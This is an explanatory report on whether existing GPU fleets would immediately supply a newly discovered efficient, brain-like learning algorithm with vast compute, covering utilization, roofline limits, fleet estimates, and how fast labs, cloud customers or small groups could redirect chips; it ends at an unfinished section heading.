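# Whether installed GPU fleets would give an efficient new algorithm instant enormous compute

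## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialised chips in data centres. Companies have installed millions of these chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which they bought to run one family of algorithms. Some researchers think a different and far more efficient way of learning has yet to be discovered, perhaps one close to what the human brain does. If somebody found it, the owners of these chips could load the new program onto machines that are already running, without first building a chip factory or a power station.

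Assuming that someone discovers an efficient new algorithm, several easily confused quantities determine whether existing GPUs would immediately supply it with enormous computing power. The algorithm might suit GPUs badly and reach only a tenth of their rated speed. Its discoverers might own few chips and have trouble renting more. One working system might need a single chip or ten thousand.

### Byrnes's scenario

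An extreme version of the case comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, in *Foom & Doom 1*. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive to superhuman AI. Byrnes does not expect LLMs ever to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out ambitious projects without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of revenue a year. He expects a different class of learning algorithm to get there, and cites the human cortex as evidence that one exists. He sees the cortex as a more or less uniform learning machine that starts out random. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and nobody yet knows how it works. An AGI that used the same learning principles would be a *brain-like AGI*.

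Byrnes guesses that such a system, thinking at human level and speed, would need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to run and to learn everything from scratch. He also estimates that the learning would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, his point of comparison, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new algorithm would need about 2 × 10²². He presents these figures as opinion and defends them elsewhere, mainly in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which starts from the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second.

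In Byrnes's scenario, one chip is enough for the first success, and the installed fleet (all the AI chips already working in data centres, whoever owns them) matters for what happens afterwards. He expects that by then the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs.

A critic in the comments under the essay thinks the fleet would matter earlier. He expects the first useful versions of any new algorithm to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. In that case, somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU sufficed for superintelligence. Progress in that period would depend on how fast developers could add computing power, which he thinks would be fairly quick if the LLM data centres still existed and much slower if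 the world had to manufacture the chips first. Byrnes thinks the fleet mostly determines how many copies of a good system there are, while the critic thinks it also determines how early an inefficient one works at all.

### Would GPUs still be useful?

Both views assume that chips bought for language models can run an algorithm quite unlike a language model. *Fungibility* is the extent to which chips bought for one algorithm can serve another. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* questioned this assumption, asking why GPUs would remain useful when an algorithm far enough from today's neural networks might need a new type of hardware. The reader added that a large enough efficiency gain might make this concern irrelevant.

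Byrnes answered that GPUs would not be the best possible chip for the new algorithm but would work well enough after some software research. He pointed out that engineers originally designed GPUs to draw graphics, and that people already use them to run many AI algorithms other than deep neural networks. He expects the software work to come early, while most of the field still sees the new approach as irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months spent speeding up and parallelizing the algorithm would make the run much shorter.

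A second commenter agreed and placed GPUs between two other kinds of chip. An ordinary processor (CPU) is better for programs with many branching decisions, and a custom chip is more efficient for an algorithm that has stopped changing. GPUs are suited to exploring new algorithms if they apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once.

Another commenter, who was more cautious about time, expected that programmers could translate any such design into a form that runs efficiently on GPUs or TPUs (Google's AI chips). They could do this even for a "neurosymbolic" design, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. But researchers would have to think of the translation and then carry it out, which might take years if the original form were too inefficient.

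None of the three thinks the chips would be useless. They disagree about when the work gets done, and nobody in the exchange offers a measurement. A selection effect supports Byrnes: researchers try out ideas on the hardware they have, so an algorithm that ran very slowly on GPUs would be unlikely to produce results that anyone noticed. But running well enough on ten GPUs to impress people is much easier than running well on a million, and a neglected method has few engineers to tune it.

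The same gap affects a more general argument for speed. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask observes that developers can install a software improvement the day after someone invents it, whereas cloud companies need months to buy and set up new GPUs. He is right about delivery, but his examples are improvements to training procedures and other parts of LLMs, for which fast GPU programs already exist. An unfamiliar algorithm can spread at that speed only after somebody has written a fast GPU program for it.

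### What a chip's rated speed means

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and Nvidia makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres. Because the fleet includes different kinds of chips, this report counts them in *H100-equivalents*, which measure each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes AI computing as having run mostly on GPUs so far, particularly Nvidia's, with other designs gaining ground.

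Developers use these chips for two jobs. *Training* adjusts a network's weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned, over a very large number of examples. *Running* the system uses the finished weights to produce answers, and each running instance is a *copy*. Training an LLM takes far more computation than running a copy of it. The research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU at under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. No one could have trained those earlier models on such a card in any reasonable time. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning while it runs, which would make the two jobs harder to separate. His claim that one gaming GPU is enough for both goes far beyond what is true of LLMs.

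Work is measured in *FLOPs*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *FLOP/s* is the number of these done per second. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training, though no real program reaches it. *Utilization* is the share of the peak that a program achieves. A GPU can run day and night at 5% utilization, because the term doesn't measure how many hours a chip is busy or how much of a fleet is in use. TechPowerUp says GPUs usually achieve 30–40% on language models. That figure comes from coverage of Etched, a start-up that claims 90% for its rival chip and so has an interest in making GPUs look wasteful. A figure of 40% is good enough for a worked example.

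Byrnes expects researchers to train on something like ten H100s and to finish in perhaps a couple of weeks, but the training time depends on utilization. Ten H100s have a combined peak of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They would take 58 days to perform 2 × 10²² operations at 40% utilization, and about 230 days at 10%. To finish in two weeks, the researchers would need about 40 H100s at 40% utilization or 165 at 10%. His figures are therefore a little optimistic taken together, unless the algorithm needs even less computation than he says. But even 165 H100s is a tiny cluster for an industry with millions of chips.

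Much of the shortfall from peak speed comes from moving data. A chip keeps the weights in main memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units before using them. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second it can move this way. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a program did only one multiplication and one addition with a two-byte weight each time it fetched it, utilization would be about 0.3%.

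The standard remedy is to process inputs in a *batch*, a group that the chip handles together so that it fetches each weight once for all of them. Programmers implement this in *kernels*, low-level programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, and utilization depends largely on how well the kernels are written. LLMs work well with large batches, but a new algorithm might not.

### The gain on the same chips

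Suppose the new algorithm needs fewer operations than the old one for the same result. The number of times fewer is its *efficiency gain*. The time a job takes on a fixed set of chips is the number of operations divided by the speed actually achieved, which is peak speed times utilization. Dividing the old time by the new one cancels the peak speed and leaves:

gain on the same chips = efficiency gain × (new utilization / old utilization)

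Take Byrnes's factor of 1,000, and let utilization fall from 40% for LLMs to 10% for the newcomer:

1,000 × (10% / 40%) = 250

A fleet of one million H100-equivalents would then achieve with the new algorithm what 250 million would have achieved with the old one. A fleet's *effective compute* is the amount of compute the old algorithm would need to match what the fleet achieves with the algorithm it runs.

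Running at a tenth of the rated speed reduces the gain by only a factor of four here, because the old algorithm reached 40% of the rated speed, not all of it. Utilization would have to fall to 0.04%, which is 40% divided by 1,000, to cancel the gain. At 0.3%, the utilization of the program that uses each weight once, the new algorithm would still be about 8 times faster. Low utilization cancels a smaller gain much more easily. If the new algorithm needed a third as many operations, the same fall from 40% to 10% would make it run at 0.75 times the speed of the old one on existing chips.

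The formula holds only if the efficiency gain is measured in operations. People often measure efficiency in GPU-hours, money or days of training, which already reflect utilization. If the old method takes 1,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilization and the new one takes 4 GPU-hours at 10%, the full gain on the same chips is a factor of 250. Multiplying that by 10/40 to allow for poor utilization gives 62.5, which counts the drop in utilization twice. Byrnes's factor of 1,000 compares operations, so the adjustment does apply to it.

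The same mistake is harder to notice with sparse algorithms, in which most of the numbers are zero at any moment. A reply under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the brain's operations are sparse in this way and that GPUs handle neural circuits very differently from brains. A GPU that multiplies all the zeros anyway does a lot of useless work. One can count that work as extra operations, which lowers the efficiency gain, or leave it out of the operation count and treat it as lost utilization, but one should not do both.

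### From installed chips to working systems

The gain formula compares two algorithms on one set of chips. To find out how many brain-like systems the world could run, it takes a longer chain:

number of copies = (chips installed × share obtainable × peak speed per chip × utilization) / FLOP/s needed per copy

If the fleet is one million H100s and the discoverer gets access to 5% of them, it has 50,000 chips. At 10% utilization, each delivers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes's earlier post gives 10¹⁴ as a conservative upper bound on what one human-level system needs. On that estimate, each chip runs one copy, so the discoverer has 50,000 copies. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. With half the fleet, the discoverer would have 500,000 copies. With 5% of the fleet and a system that needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would have 500. Memory sets a separate limit,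 since a copy that does not fit on one chip must be spread over several, however few operations it needs. A later commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks a brain-sized network would far exceed the memory of any gaming GPU.

For a training run, the chain differs only in its last step, which uses the total number of operations instead of the operations per second and gives a length of time.

Nobody can quickly change the number of chips installed or the peak speed of each chip, and the need per copy depends on the algorithm as it stands on the day of the discovery. The other two factors can change within weeks or months. The share obtainable rises as the discoverer rents, buys or is given access to more chips, and utilization rises as programmers write better kernels. How soon the new computing power would be available depends mostly on how fast those two can grow.

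## How much computing power is installed and how fast it could be redirected

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined peak speed of about 20 million H100s. It puts the installed fleet at that date at about 16 million H100-equivalents if a chip takes three months to get from sale to operation, and about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year, which supports the higher figure. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company has the chips, for instance when a server manufacturer buys them first, which supports the lower figure.

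The count of installed chips rests mostly on financial reports. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI therefore divides the revenue among chip models, using remarks from Nvidia's earnings reports, and divides each part by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so its larger error is about 15%.

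The evidence is thinner for other makers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its figures for Amazon as the least certain. Most of its 90% intervals, which apply to single chip models and quarters, have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. Some of the errors should cancel in the total, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices would affect most of it.

Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from speed on 8-bit numbers, so one Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, while five of Google's small TPU v5e chips count as one. The 2.5 million Blackwell chips in the estimate make up 6.4 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit speeds would change these ratios little, because chips usually do half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The fleet's size in H100-equivalents would be different for an algorithm that needed memory more than arithmetic.

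### The fleet in autumn 2026

The fleet has grown a great deal since those figures. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found that they had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), a rate that doubles sales every seven months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023 but has slowed to 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch's newest estimate. It may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by July 2026.

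The world's stock about tripled in 2025, so makers sold around 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If quarterly sales have kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a rough projection puts the total sold by the end of September 2026 at about 42 million. If chips take three to six months to install, between 26 and 33 million of them would have been running by then.

Counting buildings instead of sales gives a similar answer. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 99 large AI data centres, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. At around 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, close to the averages Epoch uses for Nvidia's and Google's chips, those sites hold about 16 million H100-equivalents. In September 2026, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute. If the current 99 sites cover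 about half, the world has roughly 32 million. The two calculations share some of Epoch's assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but 30 million is a better guess for a discovery made today than 16 million.

Figures for single sites are also rough. The database lists the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, lists the same site at only 946 megawatts, apparently because it uses an older reading. Even without such delays, Epoch expects about one in five of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

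### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

The rows of Epoch's sales table add up to about 18 million H100-equivalents, although data for the last months of 2025 are incomplete for Nvidia and Google and missing for AMD. Nvidia's chips account for 11.4 million (63%), Google's TPUs for 3.1 million (17%), Amazon's chips, mostly Trainium, for 1.9 million (10%), AMD's for 1.0 million (6%) and Huawei's for 0.7 million (4%). A program written only for Nvidia GPUs could therefore run on less than two-thirds of this stock until someone adapted it to the other chips.

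Ownership is more concentrated than these shares suggest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Anyone who discovered such an algorithm and wanted a large part of the fleet would have to deal with only a few companies, but would be unlikely to get it without their cooperation.

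Owning chips and deciding what runs on them are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, while Google owns millions of chips that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot touch because customers rent them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each of five leading labs had available at the end of 2025:

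| Lab | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of a working fleet of 16 million, or about half of a fleet of 12 million. In May, Epoch judged that the five together probably had less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, so their share has probably risen since.

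### What the chips are doing now

Among AI labs, OpenAI's use of computing power is the best documented. Epoch concludes from reported figures that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development and about half to serve its roughly one billion users. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

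The even split implies that OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents on research at the end of 2025, around 5% of the installed fleet. Those chips are the easiest to redirect, because stopping an experiment doesn't interrupt service to outside customers.

Google and Meta use much of their computing power for other purposes. Google says about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes selling access to its own Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with internal services such as recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or advertisements a person sees. At Meta, recommender systems used about half of the company's AI chips in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Elsewhere, smaller AI companies run their own language models or freely available ones, and others use AI chips for video, biology or robotics. Epoch does not attempt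 a full breakdown.

### Is any of it idle?

Rental prices suggest that little of the fleet is idle. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If many owners had unused chips, they would have rented them out cheaply, and the price would have stayed down. Even the biggest owners have sought more capacity from other companies. Google, which has more AI chips than anyone else, rents capacity from SpaceX, and Meta has signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

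Some AI chips sit idle, but fewer than data centres' electricity use might suggest. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of the power they could, and gives idle time and maintenance as reasons. But a chip that spends much of its time fetching data also draws less than its maximum power, so busy chips account for some of the unused 20–40%. Much of the true idle time probably comes in short gaps between jobs or while technicians replace a broken part. Nobody can combine those gaps into a cluster of 100,000 chips that runs for a month. A patient user with many small jobs could fill some of them, which would suit a discoverer who wanted thousands of separate experiments or copies more than one who needed a single huge training run.

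We can't tell from a 30% price rise how much capacity a much richer bidder could attract. In the earlier example, a new algorithm achieved 250 times as much on each chip as the old one. Its discoverer could pay ten times the market price for a GPU-hour and still get 25 times as much effective compute per dollar as the people it outbid. Chips therefore don't have to be idle to be obtainable, but their current users have contracts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long terms and keeps the same chips for several years. A cloud company that has promised a cluster until 2029 can't give it to a higher bidder unless the tenant agrees, and the tenant is probably an AI company with its own plans for the chips.

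How long it takes to redirect GPUs therefore depends heavily on who discovers the algorithm. Published evidence about timing is scarce, so the delays below are judgements based on contracts, prices and a few comparable events.

### A lab that controls its fleet

Suppose researchers at a lab like OpenAI find the algorithm. OpenAI decides what most of its rented chips do, so it could redirect them to run the algorithm.

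The researchers can start with their own allocation. Even the pessimistic version of Byrnes's training run needed 165 H100s for two weeks, about 0.02% of OpenAI's research capacity at the end of 2025. A team leader could probably approve it within a day, and nobody else in the company would need to know. If the result looks good, a director can take a few thousand chips from other experiments, probably within about a week.

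Beyond that point, the delay comes from persuading management. Giving one team 100,000 chips means taking them from other teams that also have results, so executives will want somebody to repeat the experiment, check that the comparison with existing models was fair, and show that the gain holds at a larger size. These checks could take two weeks to two months, depending mainly on how long a convincing training run lasts. Once executives approve the request, engineers can quickly stop the old work, because training programs save their state regularly and a halted run can be resumed months later.

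Secrecy slows the decision to redirect chips. A lab that wants to keep the method to itself will tell few people about it, which leaves fewer engineers to check the result and fewer managers who understand why their project has lost its chips. If the lab tells everyone, it can move faster, but the method will leak sooner.

The half of the fleet that serves users is harder to redirect. If OpenAI switched it off, a billion people would lose a service, paying customers would leave, and the company would lose income while planning to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. It makes more sense to redirect these chips once the new system can do the old one's job. If the new system answered the same questions with a tenth of the chips, switching to it would free the rest. But OpenAI would have to test it before releasing it to a billion people, and business customers would need time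 to adapt software they had built around the old one. Three to twelve months seems a fair guess for redirecting most of this half.

Some of the computing power that runs a lab's models is outside the lab's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use their own chips to run models from OpenAI or Anthropic for paying customers, and Epoch notes that the lab may be unable to move this capacity to research. It amounts to roughly 10–25% of a lab's total, depending on how it is counted.

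A lab inside a larger company can ask its parent for more computing power, and Meta gives a rough idea of how quickly the parent can provide it. In mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about evenly between recommender systems and advanced AI. Late that year Mark Zuckerberg made advanced AI his priority and promised his new lab as much computing power as any in the industry. By the spring of 2026 Epoch thought it plausible that the balance had shifted significantly toward advanced AI, but had not measured it. If so, the shift took some months even with the chief executive behind it, partly because the recommender systems earn the money that pays for everything else.

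A lab of this kind could plausibly be running the new algorithm on several hundred thousand H100-equivalents within one to three months. This assumes that its program runs on all the chips in its research fleet. That is doubtful at Anthropic, where Trainium chips made up around half of the power capacity at the end of 2025.

### A cloud customer

A company that rents a few thousand GPUs can load a new program onto them the same day, but it will have difficulty getting more GPUs.

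The algorithm's developer can rent small amounts of additional compute at short notice at the going price. At an illustrative $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, 5,000 of them cost about $11 million a month, which a successful start-up can afford, though finding them in a tight market might take days or weeks. At the same price, 100,000 would cost about $220 million a month and a million would cost $2.2 billion. No cloud company would reserve that much without proof that the customer can pay. A block of that size is also unlikely to be free, so somebody else would have to give it up.

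In 2026 Anthropic was short of computing power because its revenue had risen so fast, and it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement also covered part of Colossus 2 and could cost up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic had spent on computing in 2025. If all of that money had gone to Colossus 1, the price would have been $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with a little over $2 an hour for one-year H100 rentals in 2024. The share of Colossus 2 lowers the true figure by an unknown amount, but Epoch still suspects a large premium.

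It is harder to establish how long the handover took. Epoch described the agreement on 20 May 2026, and its record of the largest data centres, which first appeared in June, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. Neither gives the date when Anthropic's programs began to run there. Anthropic's computing bill was reportedly going to rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter to about $6 billion in the second. That increase is close to what the whole Colossus agreement would cost over three months, so a large part of the capacity may have changed hands within weeks. However, Anthropic had signed other contracts that spring and could have been paying for those.

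Renting computing power was probably faster than building it. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and didn't reach 200,000 until February 2025, even though the company behind it is known for building quickly.

The Colossus rental took place under unusually favorable conditions. xAI owned the entire site and had other capacity, since it was expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic, the tenant, had revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year and already knew how to run its models on large clusters. Even so, the rental gave Anthropic about 2% of the world's working fleet as it stood at the end of 2025. A discoverer who wanted 20% would need ten such agreements, with owners who had less and less reason to rent out their chips.

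The customer could also bid for chips that nobody uses yet. Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a sponsored graphic. But many new chips are reserved before they leave the factory. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity, to be delivered over several years. The customer would have to buy out such a reservation or wait for the next one, then wait between a few weeks and three months for installation.

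An ordinary cloud customer could need days or weeks to get thousands of chips, and perhaps two to six months to get 100,000. Money and existing contracts cause most of the delay. A customer as large as Anthropic is in a far better position because it can redirect its own research chips while it negotiates for more.

### A small group

In Byrnes's scenario, the discoverers might have almost no computing power of their own. They could be a university laboratory or a few people with savings. For a first demonstration, they could rent 165 H100s for two weeks, which would cost about $170,000 at $3 an hour each, and a cloud company might provide them within days. If the algorithm needed 1,000 times as much computation, as the critic of *Foom & Doom 1* expects of early versions, the bill would be about $170 million, and the group would need a backer before it had anything impressive to show.

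After a successful demonstration, the group can try to rent chips on a larger scale, but its main obstacles will be raising money and keeping the method secret. Investors will ask how the system works, and the group will be reluctant to tell them because anyone who understood the method could copy it. The group can demonstrate the system without revealing the method, but AI investors have seen misleading demonstrations before and will want independent tests. Raising several hundred million dollars might take one to six months, after which the group would have to wait for chips like any other cloud customer.

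Selling the discovery to a large lab removes the need to raise money or rent chips, since the lab already has both. But the lab has to believe the claim before it pays, and the sellers have to protect themselves before they explain it, so lawyers will spend some weeks negotiating a confidentiality agreement and a price. The lab's managers must then check the idea and be persuaded by it, as they would with an internal discovery, but they will be more suspicious because it came from outside. Two to six months from the first meeting to the first 100,000 chips seems plausible. It could take much less time if the demonstration were so striking that several labs competed to buy the discovery.

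If the group publishes the algorithm instead, it gives up control, and every owner of chips can start at once. Trask's point that people can copy software in a day applies here. They would first have to believe that the algorithm works, but a very efficient algorithm is easy to test. If a convincing run takes 165 chips and two weeks, hundreds of companies and universities could repeat it within a month of publication, whereas only the largest labs could check a run that needed 100,000 chips.

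A manager who hesitates to stop a large training run for a colleague's strange idea may hesitate less on learning that four rival labs have the same paper. If all five labs in the table divided their chips as OpenAI did, they had about 3 million H100-equivalents on research at the end of 2025, between a fifth and a quarter of the working fleet. Each lab could begin moving its research chips to the new algorithm within weeks of a successful replication, without outside approval or renting more chips. Publication is therefore probably the route that puts the most chips on the algorithm soonest, even though it leaves the discoverers with the smallest share of the fleet for themselves.

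## Why an unfamiliar algorithm uses only part of a GPU's speed

If five labs moved three million H100-equivalents to a new algorithm within weeks of its publication, the amount of work those chips did would depend on utilization. The earlier examples assumed 10% for the new algorithm and 40% for language models. Engineers can use the *roofline model* to estimate the highest utilization a program could reach. The estimate requires two facts about the chip and one about the program.

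### The roofline model

A GPU can fetch numbers from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook by engineers then at Google DeepMind, gives each activity a time:

time for arithmetic = operations / peak FLOP/s

time for moving data = bytes moved / memory bandwidth

If the two overlap perfectly, the program takes as long as the longer one. If they don't overlap at all, it takes the sum of their times, which is at most twice as long, so the longer time is a decent estimate either way.

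Which one is larger depends on the program's *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Intensity times bandwidth is the speed that memory can keep up with, and therefore:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat. It levels off where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth, a ratio that ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of course slides from Argonne National Laboratory, calls "machine balance". At lower intensities, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

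Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 at 16-bit precision, but How To Scale Your Model explains that the chip reaches that speed only if the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern that it can skip. Without such zeros, the peak is half as much, 989 trillion. Memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the corner lies at 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Even a program well beyond the corner usually gets only 80–85% of the claimed peak.

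### How many inputs share each weight

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a batch of inputs by a matrix of weights. Suppose there are B inputs, each a list of D numbers, and the matrix has D rows and F columns. Every input meets every weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number, the chip reads 2DF bytes of weights and 2BD bytes of inputs, and writes 2BF bytes of results. The intensity is then:

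2BDF / (2DF + 2BD + 2BF) ≈ B

The approximation holds while the batch is small compared with D and F, because the weights then make up nearly all the traffic. Intensity is therefore roughly the number of inputs that share each fetched weight, and on an H100 it sets these limits:

| Inputs sharing each weight | Operations per byte | Highest possible utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.4% |
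| 30 | 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 34% |
| 295 | 295 | 100% |

Assuming 10% utilization therefore means assuming that about 30 inputs share each weight and that nothing else lowers utilization. LLM training easily exceeds 30, because each chip processes hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together. The roofline is the same whether those tokens come from one text or many.

A brain-like learner could have trouble finding even 30 inputs to batch. If it adjusts its weights after every experience, each input has to wait for the new weights, so a single learner has a batch of one. Many copies could run on the same chip with their inputs batched, but copies that learn separately soon have different weights, and the chip must fetch each copy's weights for that copy alone. How To Scale Your Model works through this case as an exercise. When every input has its own matrix, the bytes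 moved grow as fast as the operations, so a bigger batch doesn't help. With two-byte weights, the intensity stays at about 1 operation per byte, and the ceiling is again 0.3% of the chip's peak speed.

This matters for Byrnes's scenario because he expects brain-like AGI to keep learning while it runs. Copies could get around the problem by sharing one set of weights and pooling what they have learned every few minutes or hours, though this would make them less independent. A single copy could also use the same weights many times at once, as image-recognition networks do when they apply one small set of weights to every patch of a picture. It is unknown whether a cortex-like algorithm would allow either approach.

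Sparsity, which means using only some of the weights for each input, raises the number of inputs a GPU must process together to reach full speed. Many recent LLMs are *mixture-of-experts* models, which divide their weights into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the example of a Qwen model that sends each token through 8 of its 128 experts. Each expert therefore processes one token in 16 on average, so the system has to collect about 4,700 tokens to give each expert 295. LLM developers can do this because they have plenty of tokens. An algorithm that used one weight in a thousand for each input would need 30,000 inputs at a time to reach even 10% of the GPU's full speed.

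Newer chips change these requirements very little. According to *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation GB200 chips at 360,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That figure again counts the zeros that the chips can skip, so halving it and dividing by 72 gives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Each chip has a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second, which puts the corner at about 312 operations per byte. At 4-bit precision the chip is four times as fast and needs 1,250 operations per byte, but each byte holds two weights instead of half a weight, so about 312 inputs still have to share each weight.

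### Work that the matrix units can't do

The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s applies only to its matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. All other arithmetic runs on ordinary units, which Nvidia rates at 67 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, or 6.8% of the matrix peak. A program that uses only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic therefore can't reach 10% of that peak, however well it uses memory.

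An algorithm modelled closely on neurons does a lot of such work. It might update each neuron's voltage with a small equation, compare the result with a threshold and record whether the neuron fired. If an update reads two 4-byte numbers, does ten operations and writes two numbers back, it moves 16 bytes for 10 operations. That ratio limits an H100 to about 0.2% of its matrix peak, far below the 6.8%.

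Some of a GPU's time goes to work other than decimal arithmetic. *Graph neural networks*, for example, learn from data made up of points and links, such as social networks or molecules, and each point repeatedly collects numbers from its neighbours. Their connections are sparse and irregular, like a brain's. *Benchmarking GPU and TPU Performance with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) breaks down the training of one such network on a V100, an Nvidia GPU two generations older than the H100. Three kernels did 98.7% of the decimal operations in 40.7% of the time, while two others took 13.8% of the time and did none. In similar measurements, *Enabling Accelerators for Graph Computing* (2023) found that whole-number instructions, such as those that calculate memory addresses, dominated the training of such networks.

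### Scattered memory access

The roofline calculation assumes that the program needs every byte the chip moves. GPUs fetch memory in blocks of neighbouring bytes, which works well for a matrix stored row by row. In a sparse network, the next weight may be anywhere in memory. If the chip fetches 32 bytes and the program uses only one two-byte weight from them, fifteen sixteenths of the bandwidth is wasted, and the limit for a batch of one falls from 0.3% to 0.02%.

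If a program has to read one address to find out which address to read next, the chip can't request everything in advance, and waiting for each read slows the program further. The *Survey on Characterizing and Understanding GNNs from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2024) reports that the sampling stage of graph networks, in which the program picks neighbours at random, depends more on this delay than on bandwidth. Such a program can fall below its roofline. GPUs also have small, fast memories close to the arithmetic units, but these help only if the program returns to the same data soon. *FastGL* (2024) found that on a gaming GPU, the needed data was seldom in these memories when graph networks gathered numbers from neighbouring nodes, and that speed fell far below the peak.

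Simulations of *spiking* networks, whose artificial neurons send each other brief pulses as real ones do, have the same difficulty to a greater degree. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its thousands of targets and adds one weight to the input of each. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a format in which each synapse takes up seven bytes: four for its weight, one for the signal's delay and two to identify the target. Even with no wasted bandwidth, one addition per seven bytes would limit an H100 to 480 billion additions a second, or 0.05% of its peak.

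Storing the whole matrix, including the zeros, would make memory access regular again but wouldn't make this program efficient. In the piece of cortex that Schöfmann and colleagues simulate, about 5% of the possible connections exist and only about one neuron in 3,000 fires in any time step, so more than 99.99% of the multiplications would involve a zero.

### Branching and steps that must wait

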